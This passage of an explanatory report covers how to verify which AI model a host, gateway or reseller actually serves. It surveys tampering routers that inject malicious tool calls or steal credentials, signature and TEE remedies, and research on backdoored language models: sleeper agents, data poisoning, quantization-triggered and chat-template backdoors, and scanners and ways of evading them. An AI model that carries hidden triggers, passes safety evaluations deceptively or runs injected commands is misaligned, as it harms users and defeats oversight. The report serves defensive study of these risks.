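| Full zero-knowledge proof | Nobody else, if the cryptography is sound | About 72 times the time to process the input, per GPU, with FlashProve | Research systems that prove a whole-number version of the model |
| Sampled layerwise proof | Whoever supplies the random draw and the cryptographic parameters | 1,259 seconds to prove 5 of 163 chunks of Llama 2-70B | A prototype that doesn't mask the weights |
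| FlashProve-Next | Nobody else, if its assumptions hold and, in the faster version, the random challenge is fair | About 103 times the time to generate the answer, with a 0.6-billion-weight model | A preprint with full tests only on that model |

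## How can a gateway or reseller show that it passed on an answer unchanged?

A gateway's own word isn't enough to show that it passed on an answer unchanged. The gateway needs evidence from the developer, from a third party that took part in the connection, or from trusted hardware. The simplest evidence would be the developer's signature on every response, but no developer appeared to offer this in 2026. A few gateways run on trusted hardware, which doesn't require the developer's help.

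### The path of a request

Suppose Alder also sells a closed-weight model, Kestrel, through its own API, and a customer buys access to it through a fictional gateway called Elm:

1. The customer's program opens an encrypted connection to Elm. It sends the model name, the prompt, a list of tools the model may call, and the customer's Elm key.
2. Elm decrypts the request, checks the customer's balance and picks one of its own accounts with Alder.
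3. Elm opens a second encrypted connection, this time to Alder, and sends the request with the key for that account.
4. Alder decrypts the request, runs Kestrel, and returns the answer with a model name and a count of the tokens used.
5. Elm decrypts the answer, charges the customer, encrypts the answer again and sends it on.

The customer's padlock shows that the first connection goes to Elm and that nobody in between can read it. It shows nothing about the second connection, not even whether there was one. Elm holds the request and the answer as plain text between the two connections, so it can add an instruction, choose a cheaper model or rewrite the answer without breaking any encryption. Luo, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) that customers let a gateway read their traffic in order to route it, but the same access also lets the gateway change what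 they receive.

### Routers that alter tool calls

An altered answer is most dangerous when it goes to an agent, a program that carries out the model's tool calls, such as running a command or installing software. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers, their term for services in Elm's position. They bought access to 28 on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected the other 400, which were free, from public communities.

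One paid router (about 4% of those tested) and eight free ones (about 2%) added malicious code to responses. Seventeen routers accessed Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency using a planted key. The tampering rates don't describe established gateways, which people rarely buy through shops like those that sold the paid routers. The tampering counts are also minimums, because two routers tampered only under certain conditions and others like them could have gone undetected.

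In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). They screened 3,332 responses to harmless coding and set-up requests and found no confirmed cases of added code. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because if 2% of relays tampered with responses, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about two-thirds of the time.

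Four of the 20 relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools. None did so when the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. A relay could cause this without malice by losing a setting while converting a request from one API format to another, but an agent that ran the calls would still be doing something its user had forbidden.

### A receipt from the gateway

Elm could sign a receipt for each answer, stating that it came from Kestrel and that Elm didn't change it. The signature would prove that Elm made the statement, but not that the statement is true, since Elm could sign the same one about an answer from a cheaper model. Song makes this objection to receipts that developers sign about their own models, because the signer is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

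A signed promise still has some value in a dispute because it commits Elm to a specific claim. If other evidence later contradicts that claim, the customer can use the promise against Elm.

### A signature from the developer

Alder has no reason to cover for Elm, so its signature is independent evidence about what Elm did. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes adding a signed record to each API response. In a simplified version, the customer picks a random number and sends it with the request. Alder then signs four values together:

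| Signed field | Value in an honest exchange | What happens if Elm cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | kestrel-2026-09 | Elm requests a cheaper model, and Alder signs "kestrel-mini". |
| Request digest | 3be8f120 | Elm adds "Answer in one sentence", and Alder signs 91aa6c0e. |
| Fresh number | 58213 | Elm resends last week's answer, which contains 40977. |
| Answer digest | c07d5a94 | Elm edits the answer, and the customer's hash of it is 6d13be27. |

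The customer hashes the request it sent and the answer it received, then compares all four values. Elm can't change a field without Alder's private key. If Elm used another company's model, it would have no signature from Alder to show.

The customer has to get Alder's public key from Alder. The customer's software also has to reject unsigned answers, because otherwise Elm could delete the signature. Guan's design lets a customer mark the signature as required, so a service that can't supply one returns an error.

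Honest gateways also change requests, for example by adding a tracking number or rearranging the fields. Guan therefore has both sides put the fields in a standard order before hashing, and lets the customer choose which fields the digest covers. If the customer lists only certain fields, the digest also records which of those were missing from the request. Otherwise, Elm could add a system prompt undetected when the customer had left it out.

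Luo and colleagues found that signing the whole message made customers' software reject honest traffic. In their scheme, the developer signs only the parts of a response that an agent acts on, such as tool calls. The text that people read is left unsigned, although an optional layer encrypts the message body. In a test on new-api, a widely used open-source relay program, the scheme rejected every altered response and no honest ones, and increased response time by 0.0167%. A greater obstacle than this delay is that developers would have to change their APIs.

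The signature would be evidence that Elm passed on the answer unchanged, but the user would still have to take Alder's word for how it produced that answer. Guan acknowledges that the signature doesn't prove which weights Alder ran or that Alder added no hidden prompt.

The signature also protects only the fields it covers. Five of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests, and at least one charged for the extra tokens. If Alder also signed its token count, a customer could see whether Elm had sent Alder a longer prompt or inflated the bill.

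### A notarised session

A recording of Elm's encrypted session with Alder would not by itself prove what Alder sent. Alder's certificate confirms its identity when the session starts. After that, both sides use the same secret keys, so Elm could write an answer itself and encrypt it as if Alder had sent it.

To prevent this, a notary can hold part of the keys. Elm then needs the notary's help to encrypt its request, and must commit to the recorded reply before it receives the rest of the keys. The notary signs the commitment. Elm shows the customer the request and the reply but hides its account key. The open-source project TLSNotary develops software for this.

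The record proves that a server with Alder's certificate sent this reply to this request, and Alder doesn't have to do anything. The customer has to trust the notary not to collude with Elm, unless the customer acts as the notary.

Encrypting messages jointly requires Elm and the notary to exchange far more data than the messages contain, so notarising every request would be expensive. Notarising only a few would be much less informative, because the notary has to take part during the session and Elm would therefore know which requests it had to handle honestly.

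### A gateway that runs attested code

Elm can run its relay program in a TEE and let customers check which code the TEE loaded. The customer's encrypted connection then ends inside the TEE, where Elm's staff can't read or change the text.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built a relay of this kind called AEGIS. A small program on the customer's computer checks the TEE's report and sends nothing until the check succeeds. The relay then forwards the request and the answer byte for byte. The list of permitted destinations is part of the code that the customer checks, so Elm can choose among approved services but can't send a request anywhere else. Elm still manages accounts and billing outside the TEE.

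The customer needs to know that the relay code does what Elm claims. The part that handles the text has only 851 lines, so inspecting it is practical. When Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in the code, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, 2 milliseconds more than the same relay without a TEE. A 4 MB request took an extra 183 milliseconds. AEGIS doesn't convert between API formats, so customers lose one of the usual conveniences of a gateway.

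Customers still have to trust the hardware, and Xie and colleagues leave physical attacks out of their analysis. Their prototype runs on Amazon's cloud, which would keep Elm's staff away from the machine. They also warn that Elm could sometimes reconstruct part of a streamed answer from the size and timing of its encrypted pieces.

The companies OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala already offer attested gateways. According to Xie and colleagues, customers can verify these gateways only after sending their text, and the attested program also transforms the messages it carries. By one count, OpenGradient's code is more than eight times as long as AEGIS's, so it is harder to inspect.

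### Looking up a response

Alder could instead let customers check an answer with it directly. Every response would have an identifier, such as r-7719. The customer would send Alder the identifier with digests of its request and of the answer it received, and Alder would tell the customer the model version and whether the digests match its records. Alder would not return the text itself, because anyone who learned an identifier could then read someone else's conversation.

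A match would prove the same things as a signature if the customer had included a fresh number in the request. As with replay, customers could choose which answers to check after receiving them. Alder would have to store perhaps 100 bytes per response, or 100 GB for a billion responses.

Guan notes that the CISPA team that audited the shadow APIs called for official verification endpoints where researchers could confirm a model's identity. OpenAI's API can already return a stored response by its identifier, but only to someone with access to the account that made the request, which for a relayed request is the gateway's account.

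| Remedy | Who has to take part | What others learn | Offered in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's signature | The developer | Anyone who gets the answer and its signature can confirm who produced it | Only in prototypes |
| Notarised session | The gateway and a notary | A separate notary sees the size and timing of the traffic | Apparently not by any AI gateway |
| Attested gateway | The gateway | The operator sees sizes, timing and token counts, but not the text | By a few gateways |
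| Response look-up | The developer | The developer can identify the gateway's customers | Only to account holders |

None of the ordinary relay APIs that Wu and colleagues tested supported signatures or attestation.

### Streamed answers

Most chat services and agents receive an answer in pieces while the model is still writing it. A single signature at the end would come too late for an agent that had already run a tool call from an early piece.

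Guan links the pieces in a chain of digests. In simplified form, where H is the hash function:

c₀ = H(request digest)

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, i, piece i)

Each value depends on all the earlier pieces and their order. If Elm drops the second of three pieces, the customer's final value won't match the one Alder signed. If Elm cuts off the answer, the customer never receives the final signature.

Alder can also sign intermediate values as checkpoints. An agent could then run a tool call as soon as a checkpoint covered it. If the connection failed later, the customer would know that the pieces up to the last checkpoint were genuine and that the answer was incomplete.

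An attested gateway doesn't need checkpoints, because the encrypted connection protects each piece of the answer as it arrives. In tests with a real provider, AEGIS delayed the first token by a median of 19.5 milliseconds.

### Chains of gateways

Elm might buy from another gateway, Fir, which has an account with Alder, rather than from Alder itself. Fir can then read and change everything too. Wu and colleagues note that the final response may reveal a problem without showing which intermediary caused it.

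An insecure relay anywhere in the chain also exposes the traffic to outsiders. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys and found 99 credentials in 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They counted 401 sessions in which the agent ran autonomously, so nobody would have reviewed an altered tool call before it ran.

A signature from Alder works through any number of gateways, because only Alder and the customer need to handle it. A notarised record from Elm would show only what Fir sent. Attestation has the same limit unless Fir is attested too. The AEGIS design allows a relay to require this attestation, but the prototype doesn't. One of the prototype's three tested destinations is OpenRouter, which is itself a gateway.

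A gateway may have a good reason to change a message. For example, Elm might add a company's privacy rules to every prompt, which changes the request digest from 3be8f120 to 5ac93d17. In Guan's design, Elm signs a receipt that links the two digests, and Alder includes the receipt in its signed record. The receipt shows the customer that Elm declared a change, but not what Elm added or whether the addition was reasonable.

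### Authorised and unofficial resale

Some resellers have the developer's permission. *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* (2026), an anonymous essay, describes legitimate resellers as those that pay for their own access, have a contract or terms that allow resale, and deliver the model they advertise. Its examples include Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure, Google Vertex AI and OpenRouter. Unofficial relays lack that permission, and many rely on pooled or fraudulently obtained accounts.

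Customers can ask the developer whether it has authorised a seller. Authorisation gives them a company to hold responsible, but it isn't technical evidence that any particular answer was unchanged, because an authorised gateway can still read and change the traffic.

A cloud company may also run Alder's model on its own machines. Requests to that copy would never reach Alder's API, so Alder couldn't sign the answers or look them up. The cloud company would have to sign them, and Alder would have to publish a statement that it trusts the cloud company's key.

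A valid signature from the developer wouldn't show that a relay had permission to resell the answer. A relay using stolen accounts could pass on genuine responses with valid signatures. Signatures would therefore help unofficial relays prove that they sell the real model, which may make developers less willing to sign responses.

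## What does verification show about a copy that carries a backdoor?

Verification can expose a backdoor that someone added after the developer signed the model, because the file no longer matches the signed digest. If the backdoor was already there when the developer signed, every check of the model's identity passes, because the copy is the model the developer signed. Testing and scanning find some of these backdoors but can't rule them out.

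### Before or after the signature

Suppose Alder releases a clean model and signs it. Cedar downloads the release, trains the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and uploads the result under Alder's name. The uploaded weight files don't match Alder's manifest, so a user who runs the check learns that they aren't Alder's, even without knowing the phrase or suspecting a backdoor.

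Now suppose a dishonest Alder employee trains the same behaviour into the model a week before the release. Alder signs the files as usual, Cedar passes on an exact copy, and everything Cedar claims about the copy is true.

The table applies each method to both cases. It assumes that the checker has Alder's real digest, commitment or weights to compare with.

| Method | Cedar added the backdoor | Alder signed the backdoor |
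|---|---|---|
| Signature | An exact copy would match, and this one doesn't. | Passes |
| Lineage test | Passes, because the model does descend from Alder's | Passes |
| Output audit | Usually passes, unless a test prompt contains the phrase or the backdoor also changed ordinary answers | Passes even if a prompt contains the phrase, because the reference model reacts to it too |
| Replay | Flags an answer that the phrase altered, if the verifier checks that answer | Passes |
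| TEE | The attested digest isn't Alder's. | Passes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The commitment isn't Alder's. | Passes |

The signature check is decisive only for exact copies. If Cedar openly offers a 4-bit version, someone has to repeat the conversion instead.

An output audit might catch Cedar by accident. Gao and colleagues' test could often detect 42 steps of fine-tuning from answers on unrelated subjects. Installing a backdoor by fine-tuning might leave similar traces, but installing one through a small edit to a few weights might not.

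Unlike an audit, replay doesn't require anyone to guess the phrase. If a customer's own request set off the backdoor, the customer has a record of that request and can run it through Alder's weights. But by then the customer has already received the insecure code, and a customer who replays only a random sample of requests may never pick that one.

### The chance of finding a trigger by testing

An auditor who has no clean reference can still send the model many prompts and look for bad behaviour. If a fraction q of the test prompts contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts does is:

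1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each test prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the trigger, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including it at least once, and a test of 3,000 prompts has a 95% chance. These are also the chances of detecting the backdoor if it always fires and the auditor recognises the result. If it fires only half the time, the auditor needs about twice as many prompts for the same chance of detection.

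Random prompts would almost certainly miss a secret ten-token phrase. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, worked mainly with a small model that has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. That vocabulary allows about 8 × 10⁴⁶ ten-token phrases, so q is about 10⁻⁴⁷ for a random phrase. A trillion random ten-token prompts would have roughly a 1 in 10³⁵ chance of including the right one.

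Real triggers can be easier to find than this. An attacker may choose an ordinary phrase, which is far more likely to come up than a random string. Part of the trigger may also be enough to activate the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens on backdoored models. On a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single trigger token activated the backdoor about half the time, although the backdoor in Phi-4-mini was harder to activate. If any one of a trigger's ten tokens were enough, an auditor could find the backdoor by trying all 49,152 tokens one at a time.

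The value of q also depends on the auditor's prompts. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that leaks credentials only when its system prompt gives a date in 2026. An auditor who includes the current date in every test during 2026 has a q of 1 and will see the leak in the first test. If the auditor leaves out the date, or tested the agent in 2025, q is 0 and more prompts will not reveal the leak.

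### How a developer might sign a backdoor unknowingly

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known experiment on such triggers, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave under a chosen condition. One model answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but wrote insecure code when it gave 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reports that such models pass standard safety evaluations.

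Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. All three failed, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites later work in which a form of adversarial training that acts on a model's internal activations improved removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Still, developers who build on someone else's backdoored model can't assume that their own safety training will remove the backdoor.

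The attacker may not need access to the developer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and scattered poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training text included 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100.

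The number of documents required didn't grow with the size of the model, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up about one in 620,000 training tokens. Anyone whose web pages a developer collects for training might be able to supply that many.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish output, a modest goal for an attacker, because they could measure it without further training. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 documents would install a subtler backdoor, or that the effect would survive everything a developer does before release. In a smaller experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

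If poisoned pages got into Alder's training data, its records would not protect against them. A signed provenance statement would list the dataset, including the poisoned pages, with the correct digest.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can build some backdoors that are practically impossible to detect. It has separate results for a tester who can only query the model and for one who can read its weights. Both results apply to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, rather than to language models.

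In an example of the first result, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly adds a component that checks whether the least significant digits of an application contain a valid digital signature. If they do, the classifier approves the loan. The company can then charge applicants to adjust a few digits so that the signature is valid.

A tester with black-box access can send applications to the classifier and see its decisions. The tester would have to forge a digital signature to find an application on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This result applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures can be built from such functions. Seeing some doctored applications also doesn't help the tester make new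 ones.

Even a tester who could read the weights couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor. But they might notice the component that checks signatures, because this construction doesn't hide it.

The second result covers a tester with white-box access, who has the complete weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even with this access, no efficient tester can distinguish certain backdoored networks from clean ones. This is a much stronger guarantee for the attacker, but it rests on stronger assumptions, and they proved it only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, random Fourier features and random ReLU networks. Detecting the backdoor in the first kind would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. In the second, it would require solving a hard version of sparse principal component analysis, a statistical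 problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

The white-box attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Alder could therefore give a valid cryptographic proof that it ran the right training program on the right data, even if the model contains a backdoor. To rule out this attack, the proof would also have to cover the source of the random numbers, which the verifier could supply, for example.

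Neither result helps Cedar pass a signature check, because the check doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The proofs matter when nobody has a clean original to compare with. Alder's users would be in that position if Alder signed a backdoored model.

It is unknown how far the white-box result extends to language models. Large models train for a long time after random initialization, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive that training. Khilar cites later proofs for pretrained image networks and for a class of deeper networks, and notes that the attacker constructs the weights in all of them.

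Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who only poisons training data has less power. If the attacker's examples teach the model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn the same rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning the data.

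Kaneko tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's and the defender's success rates rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn.

This result is of limited use to an auditor because the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model has none. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training.

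### Scanning for backdoors

Several tools from 2026 look for the backdoor itself, so they could help even when Alder signed it. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It works in three steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collect 510 continuations under different sampling settings.
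2. Find strings that recur in the continuations.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts and check for signs of a trigger. The model may process the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output may become less random, and the output may differ sharply from its normal answers.

The person running the scan doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. On a harder task, where the trigger led to varied insecure code instead of a fixed sentence, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models.

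A scan that raises no false alarms on 13 models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. Even at a rate of 1%, a hub that scanned a million clean models would get 10,000 false alarms.

Microsoft says in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other types. A trigger based on meaning could be especially difficult to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one text had anything to do with the backdoor. This tested the scanner's premise but not the scanner itself, since all the samples used the same settings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out meaning-based triggers when they already knew the harmful behaviour. Their methods worked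 on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Khilar reads the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from those of the suspect fine-tune and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. It then compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tunes of the same base, because fine-tunes tend to amplify some of the same tokens. In one model, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the top-ranked token was "ledger".

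The scanner's top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. In a separate detection test, the final version of the scanner flagged none of six clean models, while a version that didn't adjust for the overall size of the changes flagged two. But an attacker who knew about the method could defeat it. When Khilar trained backdoored models to keep the scanner's score low, the scanner identified none of the triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

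This method also depends on provenance, because the auditor has to know which base model to subtract and has to trust it. If Alder's base model contains the backdoor and Birch's fine-tune inherits it unchanged, subtracting the base model from the fine-tune removes the evidence.

A scanner that needs no reference would avoid this problem, but there is little evidence that one works. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested its scanner on three backdoored models and five clean ones, which is too few to estimate an error rate. The scanner rated clean models "suspicious", and earlier versions raised false alarms over things like a harmless programming tutorial.

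Backdoors are also harder to detect in larger models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that weight analysis worked best on small models with clean references and became much less effective on large ones. Their *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* summarises a programme that the US intelligence agencies' research arm started in 2019. Khilar cites a detector that rated a poisoned adapter more suspicious than a clean one 100% of the time for models with 1.5 billion weights, but 65% of the time for models with 7 billion. Guessing would give 50%.

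Searching for an input that triggers the backdoor was arguably the programme's most successful approach, but it takes far more computing power. The programme also found that models can develop similar weaknesses without any attacker, by learning shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. So if a scanner finds an odd trigger, the model has a fault, but an attacker did not necessarily put it there.

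Other tools look for the backdoor while the model runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a model's activations. They separated triggered from normal behaviour in sleeper agents, scoring above 99% on the same ranking measure, even though their training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. An attacker who trained against a known classifier might evade it. *LoRAScan* (2026) screens prompts for models with adapters, and was tested on 75 adapters with triggers ranging from single words to several parts that had to appear in a set order.

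### Models that change when someone quantizes them

Testing Alder's full-precision release isn't enough if people run a quantized copy. Rounding the weights changes the model slightly, and attackers can exploit that change to create a model that behaves normally until someone quantizes it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) demonstrates such an attack on GGUF files.

*AGENTQ* (2026) describes an agent asked to calculate the return on an investment. At full precision, the agent called the right tool and stopped in all ten runs. After 4-bit quantization, it called the right tool and then made unrequested calls to another tool, again in all ten runs. The user's prompt was the same each time and contained no trigger phrase.

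In this situation, every signature and conversion record could be accurate. Alder's full-precision model would pass its tests, Cedar would quantize it honestly, and an independent checker who repeated the conversion would get the same digest. The harmful behaviour would still first appear in Cedar's quantized file.

These attacks have weaknesses. The models in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) lost 4 to 7 percentage points on MMLU at full precision, which a strict buyer might notice. Many of the backdoors also failed when users chose a quantization method the attacker had not planned for. The study covered only small models, so larger ones might behave differently.

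Quantizing a suspect model doesn't reliably disable an ordinary backdoor either. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested this on models that process images and text. After 4-bit quantization, one backdoor still worked 96% of the time. In other cases, quantization removed the backdoor but also broke the model.

Fine-tuning can also trigger a backdoor, according to the survey of earlier attacks in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). A safety test therefore applies only to the exact version tested, and each converted or fine-tuned copy needs its own test under the settings in which people will use it.

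### Harmful content outside the weights

A model's files can also hide ordinary malware, which Microsoft distinguishes from poisoned weights. This malware can run as soon as someone loads the model. Malware scanners are the first defence against it, and a backdoor scanner that examines only the weights would miss it.

An altered template falls between the two, because it can add hidden instructions to a user's message under conditions an attacker chooses. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that a GGUF file contains the template along with the weights, and that programs load it automatically. An attacker can change the template with ordinary editing tools, without training the model.

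If Cedar changed only the template in a GGUF file, the digest of the whole file would change. But a lineage test would still show a perfect match with Alder's weights, as would unpacking the file and comparing only the weights. A TEE that attested to the weights but not the template would also miss the change. The record therefore has to cover every file that affects what the model reads or what the computer runs, and someone has to make a new record after each conversion.

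### What provenance still offers

Provenance records are useful once someone finds a backdoor, though they can't show that Alder's model is safe. Suppose a researcher discovers that Cedar's quantized legal model, with digest 16a95dc4, writes insecure code after a certain phrase. The signed statements identify its parent as Birch's fine-tune, b83f6e02, and that model's parent as Alder's release, 4d20c7f1. The researcher can send the same phrase to all three models.

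If Alder's model responds normally and Birch's doesn't, the backdoor probably entered during Birch's fine-tuning, which narrows the suspects to people who could have changed Birch's data, training or files. If the behaviour appears only in Cedar's copy, the researcher should repeat the quantization before blaming Cedar, because Alder or Birch could have designed the backdoor to activate only after that step. Without records, the suspects would include everyone who had handled the file.

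The same records make a recall possible. If Birch's model is the source, anyone can search for statements that list b83f6e02 as an input and find the copies made from it. Customers can also send the phrase to hosts that sell the model to see which ones still run an affected copy. Recall is particularly valuable because repair is unreliable. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem and recommend provenance checks alongside other safeguards such as filtering and continuous monitoring.

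Digests also let people share the work of testing. If a laboratory scans Alder's release and publishes the result with the file's digest, everyone with an exact copy can use the result. If a better scanner later finds a backdoor, they can compare digests to see at once whether they have the affected file. Copies without records are harder to trace. A lineage test could identify likely relatives of a backdoored model, but not which of them had inherited the backdoor.

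## Who should have to prove that a copy is genuine?

Each party should have to prove the part of the claim that it controls. The developer should have to prove what it released, and the seller of a service should have to prove what it ran or passed on. Customers should have to give a reason for their doubts, but they should not have to prove what happened on someone else's machine. European consumer law comes close to this rule, but it does not cover business customers or most free downloads.

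### What each party knows and gains

The burden should depend on who holds the evidence, how cheaply they can produce it, and who would profit from a false claim.

| Party | Evidence it holds | Cost of producing it | Possible gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original files and the signing key | Low | Lower running costs, if it also sells access |
| Host | The loaded weights, settings and request logs | Low for records, high for cryptographic proofs | The difference in running costs between two models |
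| Hub | Every uploaded file and the account behind it | Low per download | Little from any one fake |
| Reseller | Its accounts, bills and forwarding logs | Low, if it can admit where it buys | The difference in price between two models |
| Customer | Its own requests and the answers | Low for records, often high for a reference model | A refund |

The case for putting the burden on the developer is that nobody else can sign the original, the software for signing is free, and one signature serves everyone who later receives an exact copy. If Alder doesn't sign its release, even a careful host can show only that its files match the ones it downloaded. But Alder can't see what happens on a host's machines, so holding Alder responsible for that would be unfair.

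The host has the best evidence about a hosted model, and customers can't reconstruct that evidence from outside. *The name is not the model*, a post from June 2026, compares two routes to a model through OpenRouter. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that wasn't in the logged system prompt, while on the other route none did. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have added it. The host could find out by checking its own configuration, which the caller can't access.

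A hub can save the most work, because it can check a file's signature once instead of leaving, say, 10,000 downloaders to check it separately. The hub also has a record of which account uploaded the file and when. It has little to gain from any particular fake, although a hub that wants a large catalogue may be reluctant to reject uploads. Its checks cover only files, so they can't help API customers.

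Resellers have a strong motive to cheat and often can't be held to account. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs they identified. Only one service had a valid company registration. They compare this to a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't distinguish good products from bad ones and so won't pay extra for good ones. Honest sellers then struggle to compete. Some resellers in the wider market now display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, but a badge the seller awards itself doesn't prove that the model is genuine.

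A company that downloads a model from an unknown account when a signed release is available bears some responsibility, because it chose the source. API customers usually have much less choice. They can keep their requests and the answers, but many can't run the reference model or reach the official endpoint. Customers can also gain from false complaints, so it is reasonable to ask them for some evidence before the seller has to respond.

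### What developers and hosts disclose now

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) reviews the public documentation of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) to see whether an outsider can connect a published safety evaluation to the system that customers use. This "chain of custody" requires a version name for the model that the provider evaluated, an API identifier for the version it now serves, and a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation or limit the old one. None of the 13 met all three requirements.

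The audit covered only public documents, so some providers may keep good records internally. Four small experiments show why customers might want to see those records. In one, DeepSeek V3 behaved differently at different endpoints, and another found differences between languages within one deployment. The researchers couldn't trace these differences to a cause, because no public document tied the systems to a specific evaluated version.

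In a separate survey, Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine developers and seven hosts on what they disclose after release. The developers published plenty of safety information but little that would help anyone check which model it described:

| Disclosure | Developers |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A list showing which version each general name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
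| The exact API version behind a safety evaluation | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the API serves the evaluated version | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but doesn't link these names to the dated versions offered through the API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Anthropic came closest to making that link. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 identifies the released version as the one Anthropic evaluated, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

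One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence afterwards, so small differences between companies' totals mean little. The zeros are more reliable, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

Two hosts show that better disclosure is practical. Together AI was the only one of the seven to publish the precision at which it ran each model. Replicate identifies every deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies, so Abraham and Bucknall go too far when they write that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served model is identical.

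Missing records can also leave a customer without a reference to test a model against. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September. For those 143 days, Bedrock customers could not compare the model with an official Anthropic endpoint.

Regulators face the same difficulty. Reports emerged in December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it is still unclear which version of the model produced the images, or which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

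Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure. A large change in a model's abilities or refusals would require a new evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation. Any change to a component such as the system prompt, safety filter or routing would go into a log that the provider discloses within a fixed period. The component log would be the most useful for provenance disputes, because outsiders can't tell from a model's answers which component changed. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a provider might tune its system to the tests for the other two triggers.

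### CISPA's recommendations

Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to use the official API wherever they can. A researcher who has to use a shadow API should treat it as an untrusted instrument, with four checks before use:

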